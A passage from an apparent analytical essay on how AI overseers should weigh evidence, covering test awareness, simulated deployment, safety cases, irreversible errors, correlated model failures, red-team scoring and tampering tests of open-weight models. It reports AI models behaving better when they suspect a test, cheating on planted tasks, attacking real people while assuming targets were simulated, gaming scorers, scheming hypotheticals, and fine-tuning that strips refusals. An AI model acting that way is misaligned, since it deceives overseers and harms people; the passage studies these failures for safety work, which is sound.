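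These measures differ, and a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. Anthropic uses a narrower measure, the share of audit transcripts in which signals inside the model connect awareness of a test to a choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes this share as 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A model's statements about being tested can also mislead. Forkast reports that the safety lab Apollo Research found stated awareness in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may notice tests less often or just mention them less.

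To see what this does to a measured failure rate, let *t* be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, *f*₁ its failure rate in those runs and *f*₀ its failure rate in the rest:

measured rate = *t* · *f*₁ + (1 − *t*) · *f*₀

Suppose the model suspects a test in 96% of tests (*t* = 96%), and it fails 0.1% of the time when it suspects a test and 5% of the time when it doesn't. The measured failure rate is about 0.3%. If the model never suspects a test in real use, its failure rate there is 5%, about 17 times as high. Running more of the same tests would only measure the 0.3% more precisely.

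A clean record also becomes much weaker evidence. Only 400 of ten thousand runs would be free of suspicion, and testers might not be able to tell which ones. By the rule of three, the failure rate without suspicion could then be as high as 0.75%, instead of 0.03%.

The effect can be large. In a tentative experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%), so a correction worked out for one model could be badly wrong for the next.

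Safety tests can overstate a model's danger as well as understate it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' responses to warnings, restrictions and obstacles, and all six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. A model that misunderstands a test can therefore look more dangerous than it is.

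Models can also mistake real situations for tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a security test at AISI in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In reruns, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even if the model believed nothing was real. This seems right, because the model could form the same belief during real use. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognised deserves less weight.

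One remedy is to make tests more like real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. An AI grader counted misbehaviour in the replies. The new models suspected they were being tested about as often in these simulations as in real traffic. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the rates after release.

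The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a way of exploiting flaws in how training rewards a model, which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but occurred at 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, including how tools behaved. They estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

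Overall, though, the method did not beat a forecast that every rate would stay the same as with the previous model. Simulation was more useful when behaviour changed. Among comparable categories in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction of change correctly 12 times out of 13. Predictions based on prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before were right 7 times out of 13.

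OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment among the methods the company now uses regularly, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. Simulated deployment works best for fairly common behaviour. Williams and colleagues could expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least 0.003% of replies, and misbehaviour just below that rate would still occur nearly 30 times in a million replies.

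### When the truth is not on the list

Suppose an overseer has a prior but doubts that the model behind it is right. A *contaminated prior* puts a weight of 1 − ε on the stated prior π and the remaining ε on whichever state is worst for the scheme:

score(*a*) = (1 − ε) · Σₛ π(*s*) · *L*(*a*, *s*) + ε · maxₛ *L*(*a*, *s*)

This criterion judges a scheme by its highest expected harm across all priors that agree with the prior π except for a share ε of the probability. It is the expected-harm criterion when ε is 0 and Wald's rule when ε is 1.

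In the code-review example, the scores are 3.7 + 96.3ε for spot checks, 15.72 + 44.28ε for full review and 50 for no deployment. Spot checks are best until ε reaches about 23%, full review is best from there to about 77%, and not deploying is best above that. These thresholds are close to those for the chance of an adversary because an adversarial agent is the worst state for both review schemes, so contamination makes that state more likely.

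With a 23% threshold, an overseer can distrust the prior quite a lot and still use spot checks, but the threshold depends on how large the losses could be. If the model is wrong, it may also be wrong about that. Suppose ε is the weight on the earlier case of a flaw that no reviewer can find, with a loss of 1,000 under either review scheme and 50 under no deployment. Refusing to deploy is then the best choice when ε is above about 4.6%. If the flaw would cause a loss of 100,000, that threshold falls to about 0.05%.

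The next table shows how a new probability or a new state affects the choice under each criterion. The last column uses an ε of 10%.

| Change to the example | Expected harm | Worst case | Regret | Contaminated prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Spot checks | No deployment | Full review | Spot checks |
| Chance of an adversary rises from 1% to 30% | Full review | No deployment | Full review | Full review |
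| Undetectable flaw added at 0.1%, with a loss of 1,000 | Spot checks | No deployment | No deployment | No deployment |

The new state changes the choice under regret and under the contaminated prior, and would do so even if its probability were one in a billion. A contaminated prior therefore shares the main weakness of Wald's rule, which is that anyone who can add an extreme state to the list can change the decision. Under expected harm, the new state adds only about 1 to the expected loss from either review scheme, so spot checks are still best. But with the probability still at 0.1%, the choice would switch to refusal if the flaw would cause a loss above about 46,000.

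### How far AI risk estimates depend on priors

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers whether a hypothetical future system that outperforms top human experts would be *scheming*, or pretending to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing its own. If the system's design, its behaviour and experiments on related models all looked favourable, the chance of scheming might fall to about 3%, but Greenblatt thinks there is only perhaps a 15% chance of getting evidence that good.

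If the probability of scheming is 3%, a developer who wanted to keep existential risk to about 0.25%, Greenblatt's guess at a roughly acceptable level, would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 13 to 1 in favour of safety. That evidence would reduce the odds of scheming from 3 to 97, or about 0.031, to about 0.0024, which is a probability of 0.24%. If systems that aren't scheming always pass a test, it can provide this ratio only if a scheming system would pass no more than one time in thirteen, which is hard to achieve when the system may recognise the test.

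How much evidence is needed depends heavily on the initial estimate of the chance of scheming. Someone who starts at 10% would need a ratio of about 44 to 1, while someone who starts at 0.5% would need only 2 to 1. Greenblatt expects estimates of scheming to stay highly sensitive to priors. Safeguards designed to work even against a scheming system could reduce the risk further, but Greenblatt sees perhaps a 40% chance that a tenfold reduction is infeasible at a tolerable cost. All these figures are one person's guesses, but they show how a developer could have encouraging results and still be far from the target.

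Developers often state such risks in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in its models. Four supporting claims each justify a rating no lower than "unlikely", and one of them relies on experience with earlier models. Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion if they are independent, but they add up to less if they share an assumption, such as that the models rarely recognise tests. The report lists unexpectedly common test awareness as a limitation. Without a number, an overseer can't tell which side of a decision threshold "very unlikely" falls on.

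### Confidence in the argument itself

A safety case can fail because one of its steps is wrong, even if the risk it calculates is tiny. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) use the example of a forecaster who predicts sun and has been right about such predictions 95% of the time. The forecast is sun, and the 95% is a separate measure of confidence in the forecasting.

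Barrett and colleagues examined part of a safety case arguing that an AI system can't give serious help to cyberattackers. That part has seven components, all of which must hold. For 95% confidence in the whole, the doubts about the components can total at most 5%. Split evenly, that is about 0.7% each, so each component needs about 99.3% confidence. Multiplying the seven confidences gives nearly the same answer, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If the developer were only 95% sure of each component, the product would be about 70%. To limit the total doubt to 0.25%, the developer would need about 99.96% confidence in each.

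Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can reach such levels for judgements about future events, and expect a complete safety case to be harder still. Two independent arguments for the same claim could help, because the claim would lose its support only if both failed. They also propose having several language models estimate the probabilities in a structured exchange. Others could inspect the exchange and reproduce the estimates more easily, though the models could all make the same mistake.

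The possibility that a safety argument is wrong can easily add more risk than the argument's calculated figure. Suppose the calculated chance of a catastrophe is one in a million, the overseer is 95% confident in the argument, and the chance would be 1% if the argument were wrong. The overall chance is then 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.05%. That is roughly 500 times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term, the case where the argument is wrong. The 5% works like the ε in a contaminated prior, except that the overseer has to estimate the chance of catastrophe in that case instead of assuming the worst.

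### The nuclear record

Nuclear power has a longer record of such estimates than AI. In 1975, the US Reactor Safety Study estimated that a reactor had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt each year. In 1978, a review committee could not tell whether this estimate was too high or too low, but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty.

The world's power reactors have run for a total of about 20,000 years, so the estimate implies roughly one core melt. There have been three major accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. If accidents happened independently at the estimated rate, the chance of three or more would be about 8%. The record suggests that the estimate was too low, perhaps by a factor of three, but three accidents are weak evidence. The comparison is also imperfect because the study examined two American plants, and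 Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. American reactors have run for a total of about 5,000 years with one major core melt, while the estimate implies 0.25.

Counting reactors instead of accidents makes the estimate look much worse. Three cores melted at Fukushima, bringing the total to five. If reactors failed independently, the chance of five or more would be about 0.4%. But one tsunami, far higher than the plant was designed for, disabled the power supplies that should have kept all three cores cool. An assessor who multiplied separate failure probabilities for the backup systems would have missed this shared cause. AI systems may have the same problem when many copies of one model write code and another copy reviews it, since whatever misleads one copy may mislead the rest.

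### When a rough number is good enough

The Reactor Safety Study was still useful, because engineers could have acted on its ranking of the dangers even if they had distrusted its estimate of the total risk. It found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that had received most of the attention. Four years later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with a minor fault, and a valve that stuck open let coolant escape while the operators misread what was happening.

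Barrett and colleagues defend their numbers in a similar way. They found credible figures very hard to produce, but think trying to produce them improves a safety case, partly because it shows which doubts to address first. Rough forecasts can also help allocate effort. Jones and colleagues used theirs to choose which of two models should search for harmful prompts. Their choice was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was better more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, their choice was right 79% of the time.

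A rough estimate is also enough when its whole range falls on one side of a threshold. The code-review threshold is about 24%, so an estimate of 1% that could be wrong by a factor of ten still favours spot checks, because the probability would be at most 10%. An estimate of 5% with the same uncertainty doesn't settle the choice, because the probability could be as high as 50%.

The factor of ten is also an estimate. Developers can check it for common misbehaviour by comparing their forecasts with what happens after release, as Williams and colleagues did. But nobody has a record of past forecasts to check for a patient adversary, so an overseer who writes "1%, give or take a factor of ten" is guessing both the probability and the margin of error.

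## Whether errors can be undone and learned from

An overseer who doubts an estimate can sometimes act on it anyway, watch what goes wrong and correct the estimate. This works when mistakes are visible and easy to reverse, because a bad estimate then does harm only until the overseer corrects it. If one mistake can do permanent damage, the overseer may learn the true failure rate too late to use it.

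### Low stakes and cumulative regret

Paul Christiano distinguished low-stakes from high-stakes settings in *Low stakes alignment* (2021). A setting is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of a system's decisions, and care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. In a high-stakes setting, a few decisions can do serious harm before developers retrain the system.

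Guarantees for low-stakes settings usually limit *cumulative regret*. Minimax regret, as discussed so far, applies to a single choice between schemes. Cumulative regret adds up a system's losses over *T* rounds and subtracts the total for the best fixed policy in hindsight:

Regret(*T*) = Σₜ ℓₜ(system) − min over fixed policies *p* of Σₜ ℓₜ(*p*)

An algorithm is *no-regret* if its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, *T*, so that the average per round approaches zero. In many standard problems, total regret grows like √*T*. With losses between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants, it is about 100 after 10,000 rounds (0.01 per round) and 1,000 after a million (0.001 per round).

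Christiano's formal version uses two more quantities: ρ, the most that one decision can change expected utility if the system behaves well afterwards, and *k*, the number of decisions that pass before retraining takes effect. The goal is a total utility within about ρ*k*√*T* of what an aligned system would achieve. If a bad decision reduces utility by at most 1 unit and *k* is 100, the shortfall over a million decisions is at most about 100,000 units, which is tolerable if the work is worth 10 million. If one decision could lose a billion units, the limit would be 100 trillion, and the guarantee would be worthless.

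In a low-stakes setting, developers can retrain the system on unfamiliar situations as they come up, so they don't have to anticipate them all, but they still need a way to recognise bad decisions. Christiano warns that even if every large change took thousands of small steps, things could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that nobody understood. One reader of his post has since called the low-stakes problem mostly solved. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are evidence against that, since many of them aimed to trick their scorer instead of doing the task.

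### One fatal action

Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error each time it acts, independently of its other actions. Over a million actions, the chance of at least one fatal error is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/*e* ≈ 63%

To keep the total chance to 1%, the agent would need an error rate of about one in 100 million actions. By the rule of three, an overseer would need to observe about 300 million actions without an error to show this with 95% confidence.

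A limit on average regret doesn't help when errors can't be undone. If total regret is limited to √*T* over *T* rounds, it can reach 1,000 over a million rounds, which is only 0.001 per round. But if each unit of loss is a catastrophe, that limit allows a thousand catastrophes.

An overseer minimising expected harm can still multiply the 63% by the size of the loss, but can't plan to correct the estimate after the first failure.

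A *trap* is a state from which no later action can recover. Standard learning guarantees assume there are no traps, because the algorithms learn by trial and error. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent has no way to tell which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

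Theorists usually avoid this problem by periodically returning the agent to its starting point, or by assuming that it can get from any state to any other. Some instead compare the agent only with the best policy starting from the agent's current state. By that measure, an agent in Hell accumulates no further regret, because every action there is equally bad.

### Asking a mentor

An agent can learn about dangerous actions without trying them if it has someone to ask. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can query a mentor in any round and see what the mentor would do. The payoff μₜ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round *t*, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs:

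chance of no catastrophe = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_*T*

Regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. This total must approach zero as the number of time steps *T* grows, while standard guarantees only require the average regret per time step to do so. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

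Their first theorem shows that if the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds as *T* grows, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent identify it in another. There are too many sections to ask about, so the agent has to guess in most of them, and the small risks compound.

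Plaut and colleagues then prove that regret and the share of rounds with queries can both approach zero under stronger assumptions:

- If the mentor's action is safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in similar ones. They call this *local generalisation*.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes aren't dangerous. For some classes, the situations must also not be too concentrated on a few hard cases.

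The result is useful only if the mentor is almost always safe, because the agent's performance approaches the mentor's and not perfection.

The algorithm mostly follows an ordinary learning method but asks for help when a situation is unlike those it has asked about before. It still makes mistakes, but only where the mentor took the same action in a similar situation, so each one adds little risk. If it makes 20 mistakes and each adds at most 0.05% to the chance of catastrophe, together they add at most 1%.

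The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also earn rewards in a world with traps and no resets. It compares the agent's results with those the mentor would have had from the same starting point, so an agent that enters Hell while the mentor reaches Heaven has a regret of nearly *T*, the number of rounds. Regret and queries both grow only slightly more slowly than *T*, with queries growing roughly like *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), where *n* is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, over a million rounds the agent would ask for help in about 3% of them if *n* is 1, 53% if *n* is 10 and 93% if *n* is 100. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it must detect unfamiliar situations perfectly.

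The theorems apply to an agent that asks for help whenever its rule requires, but a misaligned agent might not ask. The overseer would therefore need a separate system to decide when to stop the agent and call a person. That person would also have to be a safe mentor, and a reviewer who can't recognise a planted flaw isn't one.

### Holding a loss rate below a target

*Conformal decision theory* offers a guarantee without a mentor. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, give a system one adjustable setting λ, where higher values mean bolder decisions. After each decision, the setting changes according to the loss ℓₜ, which is between 0 and 1:

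λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η · (ε − ℓₜ)

Here ε is the target loss rate and η controls the size of the adjustments. Suppose λ is the share of an agent's code changes that go live unread, and the loss is 1 if an unread change causes an incident. With a target of 1% and η = 0.05, each incident lowers the share by 4.95 percentage points and each change without an incident raises it by 0.05 points, so it takes 99 changes without an incident to offset one incident.

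The theorem limits the average loss after *t* decisions to the target ε plus a term that shrinks like 1/*t*. If the team starts with half the changes unread, it can have at most 21 incidents in the first 1,000 changes and 1,011 in the first 100,000. These limits hold for any sequence of events, even one an adversary chooses. The main assumption is that some setting is cautious enough to keep losses below the target within a fixed number of rounds. In this example that setting is zero, where a person reads every change. The team must also observe each loss, so an incident that nobody traces to the agent would not lower the share of unread changes.

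The guarantee doesn't limit the size of harms outside the 0-to-1 scale or control when losses occur. If the agent causes no incidents for 10,000 changes, the formula raises λ from 0.5 to 5.5, far above 1, the level at which every change goes live unread. The agent could then cause 91 incidents in a row before any change went to a reviewer, and the average would still be only 0.9%. Capping λ at 1 fixes this without weakening the guarantee, but a patient adversary may need only one incident to do the harm it intends.

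One of the experiments shows the same gap between averages and single events. Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a crowd of recorded pedestrians. Its target was to stay, on average, at least two metres from the nearest person. When the robot's caution setting was adjusted in small steps, it kept an average distance of 3.3 metres but still collided with someone. With larger steps, it reached its goal without a collision. The theory also doesn't guarantee that the robot will be useful, and a robot with a fixed, very cautious setting never got across.

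### Which uses of AI are low-stakes

Most agent actions seem reversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents built on its models. Nearly half were in software engineering, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An AI model classified the actions one at a time, so the figure leaves out harm from a series of reversible steps.

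*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools available to AI agents into five classes by how far their effects can be undone. About 62% were in the lowest class, which includes tools that only read information, and 21.5% were in the highest, whose effects are the hardest to undo. These are draft ratings and may understate how hard the effects are to undo. When one author reviewed a sample with help from an AI system, 67 of the 148 new ratings were higher than the draft and six were lower.

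By their definition, an agent can restore the previous state exactly only if it has a full record of that state and the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A backup therefore can't undo a disclosure. Restoring one can also erase work that a colleague did in the meantime. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that reverting a local file doesn't retract a release, and recommends more evidence and independent review before actions that are harder to repair. In the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), undoing external effects such as payments is among the rarest system capabilities.

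A single job often includes both low-stakes and high-stakes tasks. Writing code on a private branch is low-stakes, while releasing it to customers or giving it access to their payments may not be. Drafting a medical note for a doctor to check is low-stakes if the doctor reliably catches errors, but administering a drug is not. An overseer could manage low-stakes tasks by their measured error rate and reserve strict limits or prior approval for high-stakes ones.

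Developers can also make a setting low-stakes by design. In the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, a research agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The argument depends on how many bad actions it would take to cause an unacceptable outcome. If the agent takes 10,000 actions before retraining and at most 0.1% are bad, it can take up to ten bad actions. That is acceptable if it would take 50 to cause such an outcome, but not if it would take five. In a high-stakes setting, retraining would come too late, so the developers would need evidence that the agent wasn't just behaving well until deployment.

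### Small errors in large numbers

Resetting the datacentre doesn't remove errors from the paper that has already left it. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that errors that are harmless individually could add up to harm, and that checking each claim might not catch them. An overseer would have to track the total size of the errors as well as the size of each one.

Errors can also add up across copies of one model. Suppose 10,000 copies each have a 0.1% chance of making a certain error on any day. If the errors are independent, about ten copies make it each day. If the copies always err together, none make it on 99.9% of days and all 10,000 make it on the rest. The average is ten errors a day in both cases, so average regret is the same. But if 1,000 simultaneous errors would cause irreversible damage, copies that err independently will practically never cause it, while copies that err together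 have a 31% chance of causing it within a year.

If a single error is fatal, correlation between copies makes them safer, because their failures fall on fewer days. In the earlier example, a million actions that all succeed or fail together have a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error, compared with 63% if they fail independently.

Real models are somewhere in between. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same model can fail simultaneously on the same inputs. Using different models helps only partly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from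 different companies. When one model graded others, it also overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers it shared with them.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for how much of this variation remains. If *N* agents' errors have variance σ² and average correlation *c*, the variance of their average error is:

(1 − *c*) · σ² / *N* + *c* · σ²

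Adding agents shrinks only the first term. In a test of seven models on trading decisions, the second term was about half of a single model's variance. More capable models were more correlated with each other. In a simulated market, agents with accurate information brought prices closer to the true value. When every agent received the same false commentary, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline.

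An overseer can keep some of this low-stakes by changing copies gradually. In the example with 10,000 copies, suppose an update causes the shared fault. If only 500 copies receive the update at first, a joint failure can't reach 1,000, and the overseer can withdraw the update before the others get it. This works only if the fault appears during the trial.

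## Evaluation choices that change with the criterion

A trial on 500 copies helps only if the overseer measures the right thing. Evaluators decide which attacks to try, how long to search and which figure to report, often before anyone has chosen a criterion. Someone else may then use the figure for a decision it can't support.

### Which number red-teaming should report

Suppose a red team plants faults using twenty kinds of attack. Scheme A catches 98% of the faults under nineteen kinds and 40% under the twentieth, while scheme B catches 88% under all twenty. A is better on average, with a mean of 95.1%, but B has the better worst case. B is also better by minimax regret, because it is never more than 10 percentage points behind A, while A is 48 points behind B against the twentieth kind.

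The figure of 95.1% gives every kind of attack the same weight. An overseer minimising expected harm should instead weight each kind by how often it will happen. If a share *w* of attempts use the weak kind, A catches:

98% × (1 − *w*) + 40% × *w*

This falls to 88% when *w* is 10/58, about 17%. In the plain mean, *w* is 5% only because the team listed twenty kinds. If the team had split each of the other nineteen into two variants, A's mean would have been 96.5%, even though the scheme itself was unchanged.

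Careless agents don't choose which kind of fault to make, so past frequencies are a reasonable guide to *w*. But an opponent who discovers which kind A is worst at catching can use it every time, and A then catches only 40%. B is also vulnerable if the opponent can try again after being caught. Each attempt has a 12% chance of success, so ten independent attempts have a 72% chance of at least one success. If a red team publishes the per-attempt result for each kind of attack, readers can do these calculations.

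Published scores show similar gaps. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares nine models, including the company's own Inkling, on two tests of how they handle harmful requests. All nine score between 98.0% and 99.8% on StrongREJECT, but they range from 36.0% to 96.0% on the adversarial part of FORTRESS. Inkling and DeepSeek V4 Pro both score 98.6% on StrongREJECT, but on the FORTRESS test Inkling scores 78.0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 36.0%.

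Inkling's 78.0% on FORTRESS, the harder test, is also an average over prompts. An attacker who worked out which prompts succeed would use only those, so Inkling could do worse than 78.0% under attack.

### When to stop searching

More searching finds more failures, so an evaluator has to decide when to stop. Suppose a check has a 20% chance of containing one serious weakness. If the weakness exists, each day of searching has a 30% chance of finding it. Each day of searching adds 1 to the loss. A weakness that stays hidden adds 40, and fixing a weakness the team finds adds nothing.

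Under expected harm, another day is worth 12 times the current chance of a weakness (30% × 40). The team should continue while that value exceeds 1, so while the chance is above about 8.3%. Successive days without a find lower the chance from 20% to 14.9%, 10.9% and then 7.9%, so the team stops after three such days.

The other two criteria ignore the 20%. If there is no weakness, a plan to search for up to *n* days loses *n*. If there is one, the average loss, including the days spent searching, is about:

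3.3 + 36.7 × 0.7ⁿ

The worst-case criterion leads to a seven-day search, for which the larger of these two losses is 7. Minimax regret leads to six days, because it subtracts the loss of 3.3 that the team would incur even with an unlimited search. The worst-case criterion doesn't always lead to a longer search than expected harm does, though. A team that initially put the chance of a weakness at 60% would search for eight days to minimize expected harm.

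Now suppose there may also be a weakness that no search can find. In that state every plan's loss is 40 plus the number of days spent searching, so the best plan under the worst-case criterion is not to search. Under minimax regret the best plan is still to search for six days, because the unavoidable 40 doesn't count as regret. Under expected harm it is still to search for three days, provided that the new state's probability is taken from the probability of there being no weakness.

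People who ask for worst-case testing usually want to know what a capable attacker could achieve, so the length of the search should depend on the attacker's resources. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, a model the company released in 2025. The researchers tried several extra ways to raise the model's score on hacking exercises, such as training it on another model's successful solutions, and none added more than four percentage points. But they also estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional-level exercises at least once if it had 367 attempts at each.

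An attacker looking for flaws in open-source code could make 367 attempts unnoticed, while one attacking a live system probably couldn't. The right number of attempts for the test therefore depends on which attacker the overseer has in mind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a finding by the UK's AISI that larger evaluation budgets reveal higher success rates on cyber tasks.

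A team that stops after three days can truthfully report that it found nothing and that a fourth day wasn't worthwhile. There is still a 7.9% chance of a weakness, but someone who wanted a worst-case guarantee could easily conclude from the report that there is no weakness.

### Testing a model after tampering

When a developer releases a model with *open weights*, anyone can download its trained parameters, train it further (*fine-tuning*) and switch off outside safeguards such as content filters. The developer can't take the model back, so it has to decide whether to test the model as released or after someone has tried to make it dangerous.

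A developer judging an open-weight model by its worst case needs to evaluate the most dangerous version an attacker could make, while one judging it by expected harm needs to average over the versions people will actually use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) asks developers to consider a distribution of possible versions, but also calls testing after adversarial fine-tuning necessary. It notes that standard tests give only a lower limit on the worst case.

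*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, though motivated attackers are a concern. The unskilled majority lowers the average harm, but by less than its size would imply, because one skilled person can publish a modified version for everyone else. Wallace and colleagues note that several "uncensored" versions of open models are already public.

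"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" tested gpt-oss after deliberate tampering. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who couldn't build such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, until it refused almost none. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser and specialist datasets. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to exploit a security weakness to find a hidden piece of text.

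On one test of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After tampering by fine-tuning, the model beat the expert baseline of about 20%, but it still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" level of dangerous capability. Across four biology tests, the fine-tuned model was one point better than o3 on one and worse on the rest. In separate tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1, with browsing. Fine-tuning barely helped with hacking. Scores on professional-level exercises rose by less than the margin of error, and no model completed any simulated network attack without hints.

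Wallace and colleagues say that these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. They compared the model with an absolute level of danger and with what attackers could already download. The second, marginal comparison is like regret because it leaves out harm that OpenAI couldn't prevent by withholding the model.

Two errors in the marginal comparison work in opposite directions. The team didn't fine-tune the rival models, so it underestimated how dangerous they could become and overestimated how much danger gpt-oss added. But it may also have underestimated the danger of gpt-oss itself, because it used small training sets and basic tools and didn't restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

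A series of marginal comparisons can also hide a large change. If five releases in a row each raise the best open model's score by three points, every developer can call its own contribution small, even though the total increase is 15 points. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues recommend also considering absolute risk.

Thinking Machines ran a similar study on Inkling. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests, which corresponds to OpenAI's first step. These versions gave no help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber tasks beyond what existing open models provide. The company also considered whether Inkling would make existing capabilities easier to use, a risk that a capability score could miss.

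The Chinese company Moonshot tried to keep dangerous skills out of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing hacking data before releasing the model's weights, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), the model scored 81% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the change. For a worst-case estimate, Moonshot would also need to know how much of the lost skill an attacker could restore.

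The evidence on whether filtering training data withstands tampering is mixed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a study in which filtering out biohazard text made a model over ten times as resistant to relearning the material as safeguards added after the main training did. But UK AISI found in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that filtering worked on protein models, though its effect did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. The Singapore document adds that nobody yet knows how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering.

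The zero that gpt-oss scored by refusing would be a very poor estimate of the worst case. The fine-tuned score shows what a well-funded attacker could obtain, but it would be a poor forecast of average harm, which also depends on how many such attackers there are and what they would do next.

### Realistic samples and stress tests

Evaluators can sample the tasks a system will ordinarily face or build situations where it is likely to fail. The simulated ChatGPT conversations described earlier are a realistic sample, while Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident is a stress test.

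Inkling's model card covers both everyday use and stress tests. Thinking Machines checked everyday conversations for flattery, manipulation and support for users' delusions. To estimate what the model could do without safeguards, it also suppressed the model's refusals. But the everyday tests included long conversations in which outside testers tried to bring problems out, so even those results wouldn't measure how often the problems occur in typical use.

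The worst-case criterion needs only the stress tests, since it ignores how common a situation is. Expected harm needs both kinds of evidence:

failures per task = (how often the situation arises) × (failure rate in that situation)

If a situation like the one in Anthropic's reconstruction arose in one task in 100,000, and Mythos 5 failed in about 80% of those cases, it would fail about eight times per million tasks. A realistic sample of 10,000 tasks would have only about a 10% chance of including the situation. The stress test can measure the failure rate with far fewer tasks, but the overseer still needs records of real use to find out how often the situation arises.

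For minimax regret, the useful tests are those on which the available options score differently. StrongREJECT barely helps choose between the nine models on Inkling's card, since their scores are all within two points of each other. FORTRESS helps more because their scores on it differ widely, as the simulated mice's results did in the revealing mazes.

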